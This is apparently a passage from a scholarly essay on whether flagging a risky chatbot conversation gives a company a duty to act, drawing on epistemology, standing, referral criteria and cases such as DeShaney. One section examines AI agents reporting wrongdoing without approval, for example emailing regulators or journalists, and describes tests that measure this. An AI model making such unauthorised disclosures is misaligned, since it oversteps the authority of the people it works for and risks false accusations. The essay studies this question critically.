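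In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, Sarah Moss argues that degrees of confidence can amount to knowledge just as full beliefs can. If she is right, the argument's first premise, that a risk signal is not yet knowledge, needs a qualification. The company may not know that the user is planning an attack, but it could know that there is a one-in-four chance of it. It would need good grounds for that figure, which it lacks if it cannot estimate how many of its users are dangerous.

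According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Moss holds that proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for convicting someone, requires knowledge, which means being able to rule out the relevant possibilities of innocence. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues against this account, which he says depends crucially on a moral norm.

Reviewers can use the idea of ruling out possibilities even if Moss is wrong about courts. *The Reasonable and the Relevant* argues that evidence can address possible errors as well as change how likely a claim is. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation can check the innocent explanations for the school message, such as that it is fiction. A higher score from the same classifier might raise the probability of an attack without ruling out any of those explanations.

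### Knowing, having reason to know, and suspecting

The law often distinguishes what people know from what they should have found out. A company has actual knowledge of a plan only if it is aware of the plan. It has constructive knowledge if the law treats it as knowing because it ought to have known. The Tarasoff ruling covered both, stating that a duty arises when a therapist "determines, or pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine" that a patient is dangerous (quoted in Naumov and Tao, 2019, *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*).

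Reasonable suspicion is weaker than either. It requires specific facts that would lead a sensible person to think harm may be coming, even if an innocent explanation is possible. A reviewer who has read about the school's doors and the ammunition order has such facts. An unread flag does not give anyone at the company a suspicion.

For the same reason, an unread flag does not give the company actual knowledge of a plan. Whether the company has constructive knowledge depends on what a reviewer would have found and whether the company should have had someone check. If the message was part of a thriller, there was no plan to discover. But if the conversation made clear that the plan was real, a company that left the flag in the queue for a month may well count as having known.

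Constructive knowledge complicates the idea that knowledge creates a duty. If the company ought to have known, it ought to have looked, so it had a duty to look before it had any knowledge. That duty is part of the procedural claim.

These legal categories may not match the philosophical ones. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* leaves open whether "knowledge" in the substantive law means what philosophers mean by it. A court could find that a reviewer had actual knowledge without deciding whether the reviewer's belief was sensitive.

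### Who knows inside a company

At the company, software flags the message, a reviewer reads it and a manager decides what to do. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that an AI system has no legal personhood and bears no duties, so they trace responsibility to the people whose choices shaped it. Whether or not we say the software "knows" about the message, the duty to deal with it must belong to the company or its staff.

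*AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025. According to the suit, Google had flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it. If no employee read those flags, nobody at Google learned from them that he was in danger, however many there were. But 38 flags on one account make it much easier to argue that someone should have looked.

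The reviewer who reads the school message knows what it contains, but the manager may have to make the decision from a two-line summary. Other relevant facts may be elsewhere in the company. Suppose the user wrote about "my old school", and the billing department has the user's address in a town with only one school. Neither the reviewer nor the billing clerk knows which school is in danger, but together they could make a good guess.

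In logic, distributed knowledge is what a group could work out by pooling its members' information. Naumov and Tao use this idea to define when a group deserves blame for failing to warn. They acknowledge that, under their definition, if one group is to blame, so is every larger group that contains it. They describe several ways to pick out the smallest group responsible but don't choose between them.

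A large company holds many facts that nobody has put together, so treating it as knowing everything it could work out would be too demanding. Distributed knowledge is more useful as a guide to constructive knowledge. If the reviewer could have got the address with one message to billing, the company ought to have known which school it was, but it has a better excuse if finding out would have taken months of cross-checking records.

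### Knowing how someone else could prevent the harm

A company that is sure about the plan may still not know what anyone should do about it. Naumov and Tao show this with a simplified version of the Tarasoff case. Prosenjit Poddar's depression will peak in either October or November, and Tatiana Tarasoff's parents can take her away during one of those months. If they choose the month of the peak, she lives. The university, whose clinic was treating Poddar, knows that the peak will come in October, so it knows how the parents can save her. The parents do not know which month to choose, so Naumov and Tao do not blame them, even though they could have prevented her death.

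Naumov and Tao write this as B with two labels, one for the group that knew (C) and one for the group that could have acted (D). The formula is true of a harm if two conditions hold:

1. The harm happened.
2. D had some course of action that would have prevented the harm in every situation that C could not tell apart from the real one.

Now suppose the user plans to attack North School. The company has narrowed the target to North or South, and the education authority can close schools for the day.

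| Authority's action | Attack planned at North | Attack planned at South | No attack planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close North only | no attack | attack | no attack |
| Close South only | attack | no attack | no attack |
| Close both | no attack | no attack | no attack |

Suppose first that the company is sure there is a plan, so the last column doesn't apply, and that the authority can close only one school. No single closure works in both of the remaining columns. The company knows that the authority could prevent the attack, but not how. It would know how if a reviewer learned that the target is North. It would also know how, without learning anything more, if the authority could close both schools. So what a company needs to know to give a useful warning depends partly on what others can do with the warning.

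Someone can also know how to prevent a harm without knowing that it will happen. In Naumov and Tao's model, the university does not know that Poddar will attack, because he may still decide not to. It knows only that Tarasoff will be safe if she is away in October. Likewise, a company that can't tell whether a text is a plan or a thriller still knows that closing both schools would prevent an attack at either. If an attack followed, the company would be blameworthy under the definition for not warning the authority.

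That seems too harsh for a company with 1,000 false alarms in its queue, each of which could close two schools. The model leaves out probabilities and costs, so it cannot show whether a warning was worth giving. It shows what a company must know for its silence to be a failure to pass on a solution, which is different from knowing that the user is dangerous.

### When a risk is enough

People take many precautions without knowing that anything is wrong. Enoch and colleagues give the example of avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a questionable record. They also suggest that some decisions about precautions can rest on statistics without arousing suspicion. If a duty of precaution requires only a risk, the company might owe the pupils protection because of the flag alone, even though a flag isn't knowledge.

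A company's lack of knowledge doesn't by itself show that it has no duty. The company could, for instance, stop its chatbot from helping anyone plan an attack without knowing anything about a particular user. It could also send a flagged user the number of a crisis line.

A police referral is harder to treat as a mere precaution because it singles out a person whom the police may then treat as a suspect. The worry about John applies here, though less strongly than in court, since a referral is not a verdict. The company could also avoid claiming knowledge it lacks. Thomson points out that a speaker who says "it is highly probable" instead of "I know" does not invite the listener to rely on the claim in the same way. The company could state in its referral that a reviewer was concerned and that most such concerns turn out to be unfounded.

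Thomson also compares what a listener loses by relying on a false claim with what the listener loses by failing to act on a true one. The more the first loss exceeds the second, the surer a speaker must be before saying "I know". In the school case the second loss is far greater, which seems to favour speaking up on weak evidence. But in her everyday examples both losses fall on the same person, whereas here the user loses if the alarm is false and the pupils lose if a real danger goes unreported.

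Insisting on knowledge can also be unfair to potential victims. In *Justice in epistemic gaps*, Lewis Ross (2021) argues that courts should sometimes impose liability on statistical evidence alone. In some cases of pharmaceutical and industrial negligence, someone in a group clearly caused the harm but nobody can show who, and Ross argues that giving up can seriously wrong the person harmed. His cases concern civil liability for harm that has already happened, so they are weaker support for sending police to the home of someone who may have done nothing.

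### The incentive not to look

If knowledge creates a duty, a company can avoid it by not finding out. Lior warns that AI companies might monitor their users less, reasoning that they cannot be liable for what they do not know. Her proposed duty to warn, which arises only after a human has reviewed a flag, would preserve some of this incentive unless companies also had to review flags.

The usual reply is the doctrine of wilful blindness. Broadly, it treats people who strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it as though they knew it. A courier who suspects there are drugs in a suitcase cannot escape blame by refusing to open it.

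The doctrine only partly fits the flagged messages. With about 9 planners expected among its 1,009 flagged users, the company can be almost certain that the queue contains at least one, but it has no strong suspicion of any particular user. A court might decide that the company was not blind to a particular user's plan, but if it asked about the presence of planners in the queue, it could decide that the company was blind to that. The second question seems more important morally. A company that deletes the queue unread has good reason to think it is discarding real cases, and it doesn't know which they are because it chose not to look.

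The argument from wilful blindness is much weaker against a company that never installed a classifier. The company may know that a few of its million users are probably dangerous, but the postal service knows the same about its customers, and few people think it should open every letter. Anyone who thinks the company should look for dangerous users must argue for a duty to monitor that does not depend on what it already knows.

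A company's reasons for not scanning conversations also matter. It might have promised its users privacy, or it might have stopped scanning because its lawyers said that flags create liability. The service could be identical in either case, and an outsider might need the company's internal emails to learn the reason.

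## Who has authority to act on what they know

Suppose a reviewer has read enough of the conversation to be sure that the user plans to attack North School on Monday. Knowing this does not give her authority to do whatever would stop the attack. She is not allowed to search the user's house or close the school, and her employer may let her suspend an account but not call the police. Authority to act, as defined earlier, combines the ability, permission and standing to respond in a given way. Ability includes both means and competence, and people often have one without the other.

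### Means and competence

The principle that "ought" implies "can", usually credited to Kant, means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If the user signed up under a false name and hid their location, the company has no duty to tell the police where the user lives. It may still have a duty to pass on what it does know, such as the name of the school.

The principle that no one has a duty to do the impossible is less of an excuse for someone who caused their own inability. If a company deletes a flagged user's address on Friday and so cannot identify them on Monday, it has no duty to identify them then, but it is still at fault for deleting the address.

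Some responses to a risk take more competence than others. Almost anyone can ask a user whether they are all right. Judging whether a threat is credible is much harder, and a reviewer whose training covers only the company's content rules may never have learned to do it.

An analyst can reach a sound judgement without having the power to act on it. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) defines authority as permission to commit an organisation to something, and accountability as an obligation to explain a decision to people who can question and evaluate it. An executive with authority can still approve an action without having properly examined the reasons for it.

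Hill is particularly concerned about "qualification attrition", his term for the loss of caveats as a judgement moves through an organisation. Suppose a reviewer notes that a message is probably from a thriller, but that a mention of ammunition worries her. A colleague shortens this to "user discusses school attack and ammunition", and a manager approves a police referral without hearing about the thriller. Nobody has made an obvious error. Even a long report can bury an important caveat that a one-line summary could have kept. Hill's paper is theoretical, so it does not show how often this happens, but it does give a company a reason to let the manager see the reviewer's own words.

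### Permission from an employer

Companies usually spread permission across several roles. Suppose this one has the following rules, with the police included for comparison.

| Response | Chatbot | Reviewer | Safety manager | Police |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the user whether they are all right | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Suspend the account | no | yes | yes | no |
| Warn the school | no | no | yes | yes |
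| Refer the user to the police | no | no | yes | not applicable |
| Send officers to the user's home | no | no | no | yes |

Nobody in the table has authority over every response. The reviewer can ask and can suspend the account, but can't warn the school or refer the user. The manager can refer the user but can't send officers. The police decide whether to send armed officers to someone's door, but they can't suspend the account.

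Suppose it is Sunday night, the reviewer is sure the attack will happen on Monday, and the manager isn't answering the phone. If she calls the police herself, she breaks her employer's rule, but most people would think she was right to call. Lacking an employer's permission matters morally, but a grave enough danger can outweigh it.

The call is harder to defend if she thinks the chance of an attack is one in four. The company may have reserved referrals for the manager because frightened reviewers make too many of them. A rule that reviewers could ignore whenever they felt worried would prevent few unnecessary referrals.

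### Permission from the law

The company also needs to know what the law allows. The Stored Communications Act makes confidentiality the default. As Cheon and colleagues explain, American police generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of private messages, and a provider may volunteer them only under one of the Act's exceptions. These apply in emergencies, when there is consent, when the provider needs to protect its own rights or property, and when it has inadvertently obtained content that appears to concern a crime.

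The emergency exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so a provider that stays silent in an emergency has not broken the Act. Cheon and colleagues therefore treat differences between American companies' referral policies as the companies' own choices.

The exception requires a belief that there is a danger, not that the user is planning an attack. A manager who sees a one-in-four chance that the user is planning an attack doesn't believe there is a plan, but might honestly believe that pupils are in danger. The wording doesn't specify how large the danger must be.

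Whether the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled, since a conversation with a chatbot, unlike an email exchange, involves no other person. If the Act does not apply, the company loses the exception but does not need it, because the ban would not apply either. Other privacy laws and the company's promises to users would then set its limits. A court ruling that the Act doesn't cover chatbots would therefore not necessarily give users more protection.

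### Whose business it is

A person can have the means, competence and legal right to intervene but still be meddling because they lack standing. Most philosophical work on standing concerns blame. Snedegar (2024), in *Meddlesome Blame and Negotiating Standing*, gives the example of a teenager who snaps at his parent for asking him to be home by eleven. The teenager may deserve blame, but a mere acquaintance of the family should not be the one to blame him.

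Snedegar notes that a person can learn about someone's wrongdoing innocently, or even from public knowledge, and still have no business blaming them for it. This only partly supports the reconstructed argument's second premise, that knowledge does not confer authority, because the company wants to prevent an attack, not to blame anyone. I may be right to take away a drunk neighbour's car keys even if I have no business scolding him for drinking.

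In *On Minding Your Own Business*, the philosopher Linda Radzik (2011) opposes the view that everyone may punish every wrongdoer for every misdeed. She thinks this view follows from Stephen Darwall's theory of moral obligation. She defends principles for deciding who has standing to impose social sanctions. In a passage that Snedegar quotes, she says that people are often unsure what counts as their business, and that they consider how serious the wrong is, how close they are to the people involved, and whether other bystanders are closer.

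Snedegar adds that the people concerned can sometimes decide who has authority to act. If one parent gets drunk and leaves the other alone all night with a restless newborn, the couple can decide whether their friends may criticise the drinker. A company might argue similarly that users agreed to referrals when they accepted its terms. That argument is weak if the terms do not specify when the company will refer users.

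The obvious reply is that grave danger is everyone's business. Nobody would tell a stranger who stopped a school shooting to mind his own business. Snedegar accepts that some wrongs are everyone's business and cites feminist writers who argue that ideas of privacy have shielded domestic abusers from intervention.

I find this reply convincing when the company knows about a plan. If the reviewer is sure about North School, the user cannot object that it is none of the reviewer's business. But the company usually knows only that there is some chance of a plan, and the reply doesn't show that a small chance of grave danger is also everyone's business.

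In *Uncertainty in Everyday Life*, a 2014 essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, Radzik discusses bystanders who are unsure whether someone is in danger. Her examples are neighbours shouting behind a wall, and a man at an office party flirting with a woman who keeps drinking. If violence or coercion had clearly begun, she writes, the need to intervene would be obvious. But the couple may make up in five minutes, and both people at the party may welcome the flirtation. In each case, a chance to prevent abuse may seem more important than privacy. But if people intervened whenever there was any risk, however low, they would change what counts as private.

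However, Radzik cites psychological studies, including work by Bibb Latané and John Darley, suggesting that bystanders often do nothing even when they could easily help at no risk to themselves. They may assume that someone else will act, or fear looking foolish. "It's none of my business" can therefore be an excuse, and an employee with a queue of flags and many colleagues could easily use it.

Radzik points out that investigating is also an intrusion, so finding out more does not avoid the problem. To learn whether the neighbours' argument will turn violent, you would have to press your ear to the wall. This is a difficulty for the procedural claim that the company must assess every signal, because the company has to justify reading a user's conversation even if it then takes no further action.

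Radzik answers that intrusion comes in degrees. You could turn down the television enough to hear whether the fight becomes violent, but not enough to make out the words. At the party, you could offer the woman a ride home instead of confronting the man. Radzik likes such responses partly because they protect someone without requiring a judgement about anybody's character. In the school case, the chatbot could ask how the user is feeling and decline to discuss when the doors open. A reviewer could read the flagged passage first, and the rest of the conversation only if that passage was still worrying. These steps require less authority than a police referral, so the company can take them on weaker evidence.

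Some philosophers doubt that standing is a separate consideration. According to Snedegar, Matt King holds that people who blame inappropriately simply have more reason not to blame than to blame. If King is right and the same goes for reporting, then whether someone has standing is part of the question of what they ought to do, and the argument's second and third premises overlap. The conclusion that detection alone does not determine what to do would still hold, because the reasons against meddling would still count.

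In *Standing and Accountability*, Radzik (2023) defends the concept of standing as a test of whether someone is eligible to act, separate from how well they act. For example, a judge's authority to pass sentence doesn't depend on good manners, and a member of the public can't gain it by being courteous.

### What would justify telling the police

Cheon and colleagues treat handing a conversation to the police as something a company must justify, though the company might say it needs little authority of its own because the police have the authority to investigate. They use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting where someone disclosed it. The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the conditions on which it moves.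 Changing any one of these creates a new flow, so each of the five stages needs its own justification.

Proactive referral begins with a conversation, in which the company uses a message only to produce a reply. At detection, the company checks the same message for risks. At review, an employee reads it, and at referral, the company sends it to the police, perhaps with account details. Prosecutors and courts may later receive the conversation, and the purpose then changes from preventing harm to punishing someone. Each stage may look like a small change from the one before, but together they could turn a message the user wrote to get a reply into evidence in a trial.

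Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria for judging a referral:

| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | required |
| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | presumptive |
| 4. Judgement | Does the decision rest on facts in the conversation, does a human review it first, and has the company published the deciding factors? | required |
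| 5. Recipient | Does the information go to someone suited to the risk, with self-harm kept away from the police? | recommended |
| 6. Minimisation | Does the company disclose what types of information it transfers, and transfer only what is necessary? | required |
| 7. Subsequent use | Does the state separately control whether the conversation itself can be grounds for punishment? | recommended, for the state |
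| 8. Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedures, and tell the user about the referral once the risk has ended? | required for publishing, recommended for telling the user |

A referral must meet every required criterion. If it fails a presumptive criterion, it can still be justified under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. A referral that fails a recommended criterion can also be justified, though it protects users less.

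Cheon and colleagues set these strengths by comparing the Stored Communications Act with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and with California's rules for psychotherapists. They require severity because all three laws reserve disclosure for serious harm, and they make an identifiable victim presumptive because only California's rules call for one. The comparison doesn't explain every choice. They make imminence presumptive even though all three laws call for it in some form, and they require human review even though none of the laws does. They say the criteria are their own proposals, which makes them partly an argument about what the law should be. A company could therefore meet every legal condition and still fail several of the criteria.

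The exception relaxes the imminence requirement to cover people who are clearly preparing an attack but have not named a date. Suppose a user has ordered ammunition and asked when a school unlocks its doors, but has not mentioned a day. The exception would allow a referral if there was concrete evidence of means and preparations, and a human had confirmed that the user intended to attack and could realistically do so. OpenAI similarly loosened its own criteria after Tumbler Ridge.

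The fifth criterion is partly about competence. Cheon and colleagues would send signs of suicide risk to crisis or emergency services, which can do more to reduce the danger. They cite research finding that fear of coercive intervention leads some people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. The seventh criterion separates the authority to prevent harm from the authority to punish. Cheon and colleagues suggest requiring court approval for any use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. Some laws against threats assume that another person received or could have seen the threat, and whether words typed only to an AI qualify is a separate legal question.

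### What the companies say they do

Cheon and colleagues then compared the criteria, except the seventh, with 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which they collected in October 2026. Three of the researchers independently judged eight items for each company, 48 in all, and at first all three agreed on 40. They then decided which of a company's documents should take priority when two conflict and judged seven items again, which raised the number to 41, or 85%. They settled the rest by majority. Agreement was weakest on severity, minimisation and advance notice. Because the three used the same guidelines, their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are right.

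Four companies said they may report users to the authorities. Google and xAI had only general provisions on disclosing information, which named no recipient. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety. It was also the only company that said humans decide, and the only one that restricted police referrals to risks to others. Only Microsoft both named the types of information it passes on and said it limits the amount. Anthropic's policy covered serious harm to property as well as to people.

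No company specified which facts lead to a referral or said that the target must be identifiable. None promised to tell users after referring them, although all except xAI have a principle of notifying users when a government requests their information.

OpenAI's good results depend on its safety notice taking precedence over its privacy policy. The notice limits referrals to planned violence, but the policy lets OpenAI share information with governments for other purposes, including protecting property. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the more specific document, but none of the companies says which of its documents prevails. If the general provisions do, no company has narrowed its referrals, and a user who accepted OpenAI's terms has hardly agreed to a clear boundary.

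The study covers only what the companies publish, so it can't show whether a company follows its own notice or how carefully its reviewers work when its documents are vague. The criteria also start from the principle that companies should use conversations only to provide replies unless they can justify another use. Cheon and colleagues call this a normative choice, and they did not survey users about their expectations. Someone who sees a chatbot as a commercial service rather than a confidant might put less of the burden of justification on the company.

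That person would still have some reason to want clearer policies. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that traffic to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance. If uncertainty about referrals has a similar effect, some people who need help may tell a chatbot less. This evidence is indirect, because nobody in those studies was talking to a chatbot.

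### AI agents that find wrongdoing

So far, people have made the important decisions. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, could in principle report what it finds without asking anyone. Suppose a car manufacturer asks an agent to summarize its brake tests, and the agent finds that someone has changed several failed results to passes. It could email the compliance office, a regulator or a journalist, or it could finish the summary without mentioning the changes.

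The agent has the means to report, but nobody has given it permission. Its competence is doubtful because it has seen only one folder. A faulty sensor may have caused the failures, and a record of the repeat tests may be in another system. Its standing is also unclear. Bad brakes can kill, and perhaps anyone has standing to act on a grave danger, but it is not obvious that this includes software.

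*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that in some contexts AI agents have a role-based duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them. It rejects "random snitching", such as emailing some authority or posting on social media. Instead, it says the agent should escalate through a series of authorised channels, which might run from internal compliance to an independent auditor and then to a regulator.

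They sketch formal rules for such a system. A disclosure counts as protected whistleblowing only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It breaks a duty of secrecy, and its target is the organisation that made or deployed the agent.
2. It goes through an authorised whistleblowing channel.
3. The agent had privileged access to the information.
4. It alleges non-trivial wrongdoing, which may be actual, suspected or anticipated.
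5. The claim is coherent and highly reliable evidence does not contradict it.
6. It goes to internal compliance, or, if the matter is urgent, to the auditor or regulator.

When a disclosure qualifies, the institution gives the reporter a pseudonym, restricts access to the information and opens an investigation. It treats other breaches of secrecy through reporting channels as unauthorised disclosures and may impose sanctions. Under these rules, the agent at the car manufacturer should write to compliance. If the cars were about to go on sale, it might be able to write directly to the regulator, but it could not write to the journalist.

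The fifth condition requires much less than knowledge. A folder of forged test results could meet it if no reliable evidence contradicted them. That may be enough for an internal report, which only starts an investigation, but it is weak support for an urgent report to a regulator. The sixth condition has a gap. Slavkovik and colleagues allow a case to be escalated if compliance fails to act in time, but under the formal condition, an agent that itself contacts the auditor is protected only if the matter is urgent. If the head of compliance ordered the changes to the brake results and the matter is not urgent, someone else must notice that the case has stalled.

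These rules would not cover the school message. Slavkovik and colleagues treat a disclosure about a user as a possible exception to confidentiality, not as whistleblowing. They discuss two earlier examples, a smart speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack and a smart house that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. They think regulators need to decide what such devices may report, and favour very strong protection for privacy in the home.

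Researchers have also begun to test whether AI models report wrongdoing on their own. Slavkovik and colleagues describe WhistleBench, a set of tests by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues. The tests count an attempt to report when an agent emails a government official, a media contact or an internal authority without approval, or saves incriminating correspondence somewhere it is not supposed to. A note to the compliance office therefore counts the same as a leak to the press. The proposed rules could protect the note but not the leak, so a model's total score would not show whether it respects the limits of its authority.

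Slavkovik and colleagues point out that AI systems now handle more data than people can monitor, which is one reason to let agents report what they see. They also mention studies of website consent banners that found sites collecting data even from visitors who had not agreed to it. A reporting function could alert the company first, then an auditor if nothing changed, and eventually users and regulators. If agents must stay silent, firms could give them work that a human employee might have exposed.

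One argument against letting agents report fraud is that they could accuse innocent people. If serious fraud were as rare in agents' tasks as planners are among the chat service's users, agents as accurate as the hypothetical classifier would make about 1,000 false accusations for every nine correct ones. An outsider could also plant evidence to provoke a damaging report, or exploit the reporting function to extract confidential information, a risk that Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can't be held responsible for a false accusation as an employee can, and Slavkovik and colleagues say the law still has to settle who would be liable. They also ask whether the European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who delegate reporting to an AI system.

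These objections are much stronger against emails to regulators and journalists than against internal reports. A thousand false alarms would waste time if sent to compliance offices, but could damage innocent firms if sent to regulators. That favours reporting internally before going outside, but only where such a process exists. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that machine whistleblowing needs much more legal and technical work before it is realistic.

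An agent with no escalation channel can still refuse to summarize the results, or summarize them and point out that they were altered. Neither response requires authority over anyone else or sends information outside the company. Both may fail if the person who assigned the task altered the results, because the agent's warning would reach only someone who already knows, and the cars could still go on sale.

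## What turns awareness of danger into a duty

The third premise of the reconstructed argument is that knowing about a danger and having authority to act on it are not enough to oblige anyone to take a particular action. A famous example from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) seems to refute this. If Singer walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. Almost everyone agrees, and nobody thinks he should first assess the signal and write down his reasons.

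The American philosopher Joel Feinberg concluded that the criminal law may legitimately punish a "bad Samaritan", a random bystander who could easily have rescued a stranger in serious danger and did not (Smith, 2005, *Feinberg and the Failure to Act*).

### The pond, changed one condition at a time

A defender of the third premise can reply that the pond case determines what the passer-by must do only because four conditions hold together. The passer-by is certain of the danger, is able to help, has standing to do so and will lose almost nothing. We can test this reply by removing the conditions one at a time.

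Suppose a passerby sees a child splashing and shouting in a pond and can't tell whether the child is drowning or playing. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), Singer tells his students only that the child "appears to be drowning", and they still agree unanimously that they would have an obligation to go in, even if it made them miss a class. A one-in-four chance that the child is drowning would surely be enough too. If the chance were one in a hundred, because children play in this pond every afternoon, the passerby wouldn't have to wade in at each splash, but he should at least stop and look.

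If a man sees a child drowning in deep water and can't swim, he has no duty to go in, but he should throw the child a rope, shout for help or phone for it. If he could reach the child safely, he would have a duty to go in, even though the danger he sees would be the same.

An observer's standing to intervene matters less. Suppose the child's mother is teaching him to swim and tells the passer-by to keep away. If the child is plainly drowning and she does nothing, the passer-by should go in anyway. Her objection matters only while the danger is unclear, partly because she can tell better than a stranger when her son is in trouble.

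The harm that intervening would cause matters a great deal, as does who would suffer it. Few people think anyone must jump into a flooded river and probably drown. Now suppose the passer-by can reach the child only along a narrow jetty where an old man is standing, and pushing past would probably knock him over and break his hip. This seems justified if the child is certainly drowning, but wrong if the child is probably playing. A company deciding whether to refer a user to the police is in a similar position, because a mistaken referral does the company little harm but may do the user a lot.

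So the reply is only partly right. As with the fire alarm, a signal can be enough to create a duty when helping is easy and harms nobody, and the duty usually holds even when a person's standing is disputed. But the rest of the situation determines whether the same sight calls for wading in, throwing a rope or only looking harder.

Even in the original case, it is clearer that Singer must rescue the child than how he must do it. If a long branch were on the bank, he could hold it out to the child and keep his clothes dry. He has a duty to wade in because there is no other way to get the child out. The pond case therefore supports the protection claim, but it supports the fixed-action claim only when there is a single way to protect.

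Singer's principle is that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In a stronger version, we ought to prevent it unless we would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. He counts doing something wrong in itself as a sacrifice, so someone has to consider what calling the police might do to the user before the principle can require the company to call.

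The principle also refers to what people have the power to prevent, not to what they have noticed. Read literally, it gives the passer-by a duty even before he looks at the pond, and noticing the child only removes his excuse for not acting. This reading could demand more of companies than the view that detection creates a duty, since a company has the power to look for dangers it has not yet found.

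Singer would reject two excuses that a company might offer. He denies that distance reduces an obligation, although he accepts that someone nearby may be better placed to judge what help a person needs. He also denies that the presence of other bystanders reduces it, so a passer-by is just as obliged to save the child when several other people are watching and doing nothing. What others have done does matter, because there is no reason to wade in if another passer-by already has the child in his arms.

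### Why strangers owe no rescue in law

Under the common law, however, the judge-made rules that most American states inherited from England, awareness of danger does not by itself create a duty to help. *The Duty Problem*, a chapter from a textbook on torts (civil wrongs for which people can sue), gives the example of someone who finds an unconscious stranger lying face down in a puddle. She knows that he will drown and that she could turn his head with almost no effort, but she has no legal duty to do so. The textbook still calls walking away morally deplorable.

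All four conditions from the pond hold at the puddle, so the legal rule is not evidence that morality requires nothing there. Judges have defended the rule mainly on practical grounds. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the majority of the Supreme Court of California called it morally questionable and said it survived because a workable standard is hard to set, especially where fifty people might all have failed to help. Melkevik's *Against Samaritan Laws* (2018) defends the rule itself, partly with economic arguments, but acknowledges that many critics see it as a failing of classical liberalism.

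American courts have mostly kept the rule that a stranger has no duty to protect someone from danger, but they have added exceptions. The main exception is for a special relationship, either with the person in danger or with the person who poses the danger. Much of the legal argument about detection is therefore about whether whoever noticed the danger had such a relationship.

### Joshua DeShaney

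In January 1982, a woman in Wisconsin told the police that her husband, whom she was divorcing, had hit his young son, Joshua DeShaney. The county's social services department interviewed the father, who denied it, and took no further action. A year later, a hospital doctor suspected abuse, and a court placed Joshua in the hospital's temporary custody. A team that included a paediatrician, a psychologist, a detective and several caseworkers decided that the evidence was too weak to keep him there. The team recommended preschool for Joshua and counselling for his father, and the court sent Joshua home.

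Hospital staff reported suspicious injuries again a month later, and once more that November. A caseworker who visited the home every month saw injuries on Joshua's head and recorded them, along with her suspicion that someone there was abusing him. On her first two visits after the November report, someone at the house told her he was too ill to see her. In March 1984, Joshua's father beat him into a coma. Joshua, who was four, survived with permanent brain damage. The caseworker said afterwards, "I just knew the phone would ring some day and Joshua would be dead."

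Joshua and his mother sued the county under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law. They argued that the county had entered a special relationship with Joshua because it knew of the danger and had promised to protect him. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument 6–3 in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a state takes on a constitutional duty to protect someone when it restricts his freedom to look after himself, as it does with prisoners and with patients it commits to hospital, not when it learns of his predicament or says that it will help. Joshua had been in his father's custody, and Rehnquist reasoned that the county had left him no worse off than if it had never intervened.

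Few rulings so directly reject the idea that knowledge creates a duty. But this one concerned only the Constitution, which Rehnquist read as limiting what the state may do to people, not as guaranteeing their safety. He said that Wisconsin might well have acquired a duty under its own tort law by volunteering to protect Joshua. European human rights law places greater duties on states that know someone is in danger. The ruling also did not suggest that the caseworker behaved well.

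Rehnquist also pointed out that if the county had taken Joshua away too soon, his father could have sued it under the same clause of the Constitution for intruding on the family. The risk of such a suit is a real difficulty for anyone acting on a first report, but it is a much weaker excuse for inaction after three reports from a hospital and months of visible injuries.

Justice William Brennan, in a dissent that two other justices joined, began with what Wisconsin had done rather than what it had failed to do. State law sent reports of child abuse to the local social services department, and information about Joshua from the police, the hospital and the neighbours reached it. Each of them could reasonably feel that their job was done, because only the department could decide whether to act. If it did nothing, nobody else would step in. In Brennan's view, a child in Joshua's position might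 be worse off than if the programme had never existed, and a state that displaces other sources of help cannot disclaim responsibility for the harm that results when it fails to help.

On this account, knowledge matters because of the role in which the department acquired it. Brennan's reasoning could extend to some companies. Suppose the chat service has a button for reporting a worrying user, and a friend who has seen the school message presses it. She may not call the police, because she assumes the company will deal with it. If the company never reads her report, its button has made an attack slightly more likely.

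Brennan wanted to give the family a chance to prove that the county had left Joshua at home arbitrarily and not because of a professional judgement. Under his approach, a caseworker who decided, based on her training and experience, that Joshua needed no special protection would not have been liable, even if she was wrong. His position is close to the procedural claim, and the case shows why keeping records does not satisfy that claim. The caseworker had a detailed file of Joshua's injuries, but the justices did not know why she and her colleagues had done nothing about them.

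### Therapists and the police in Tarasoff

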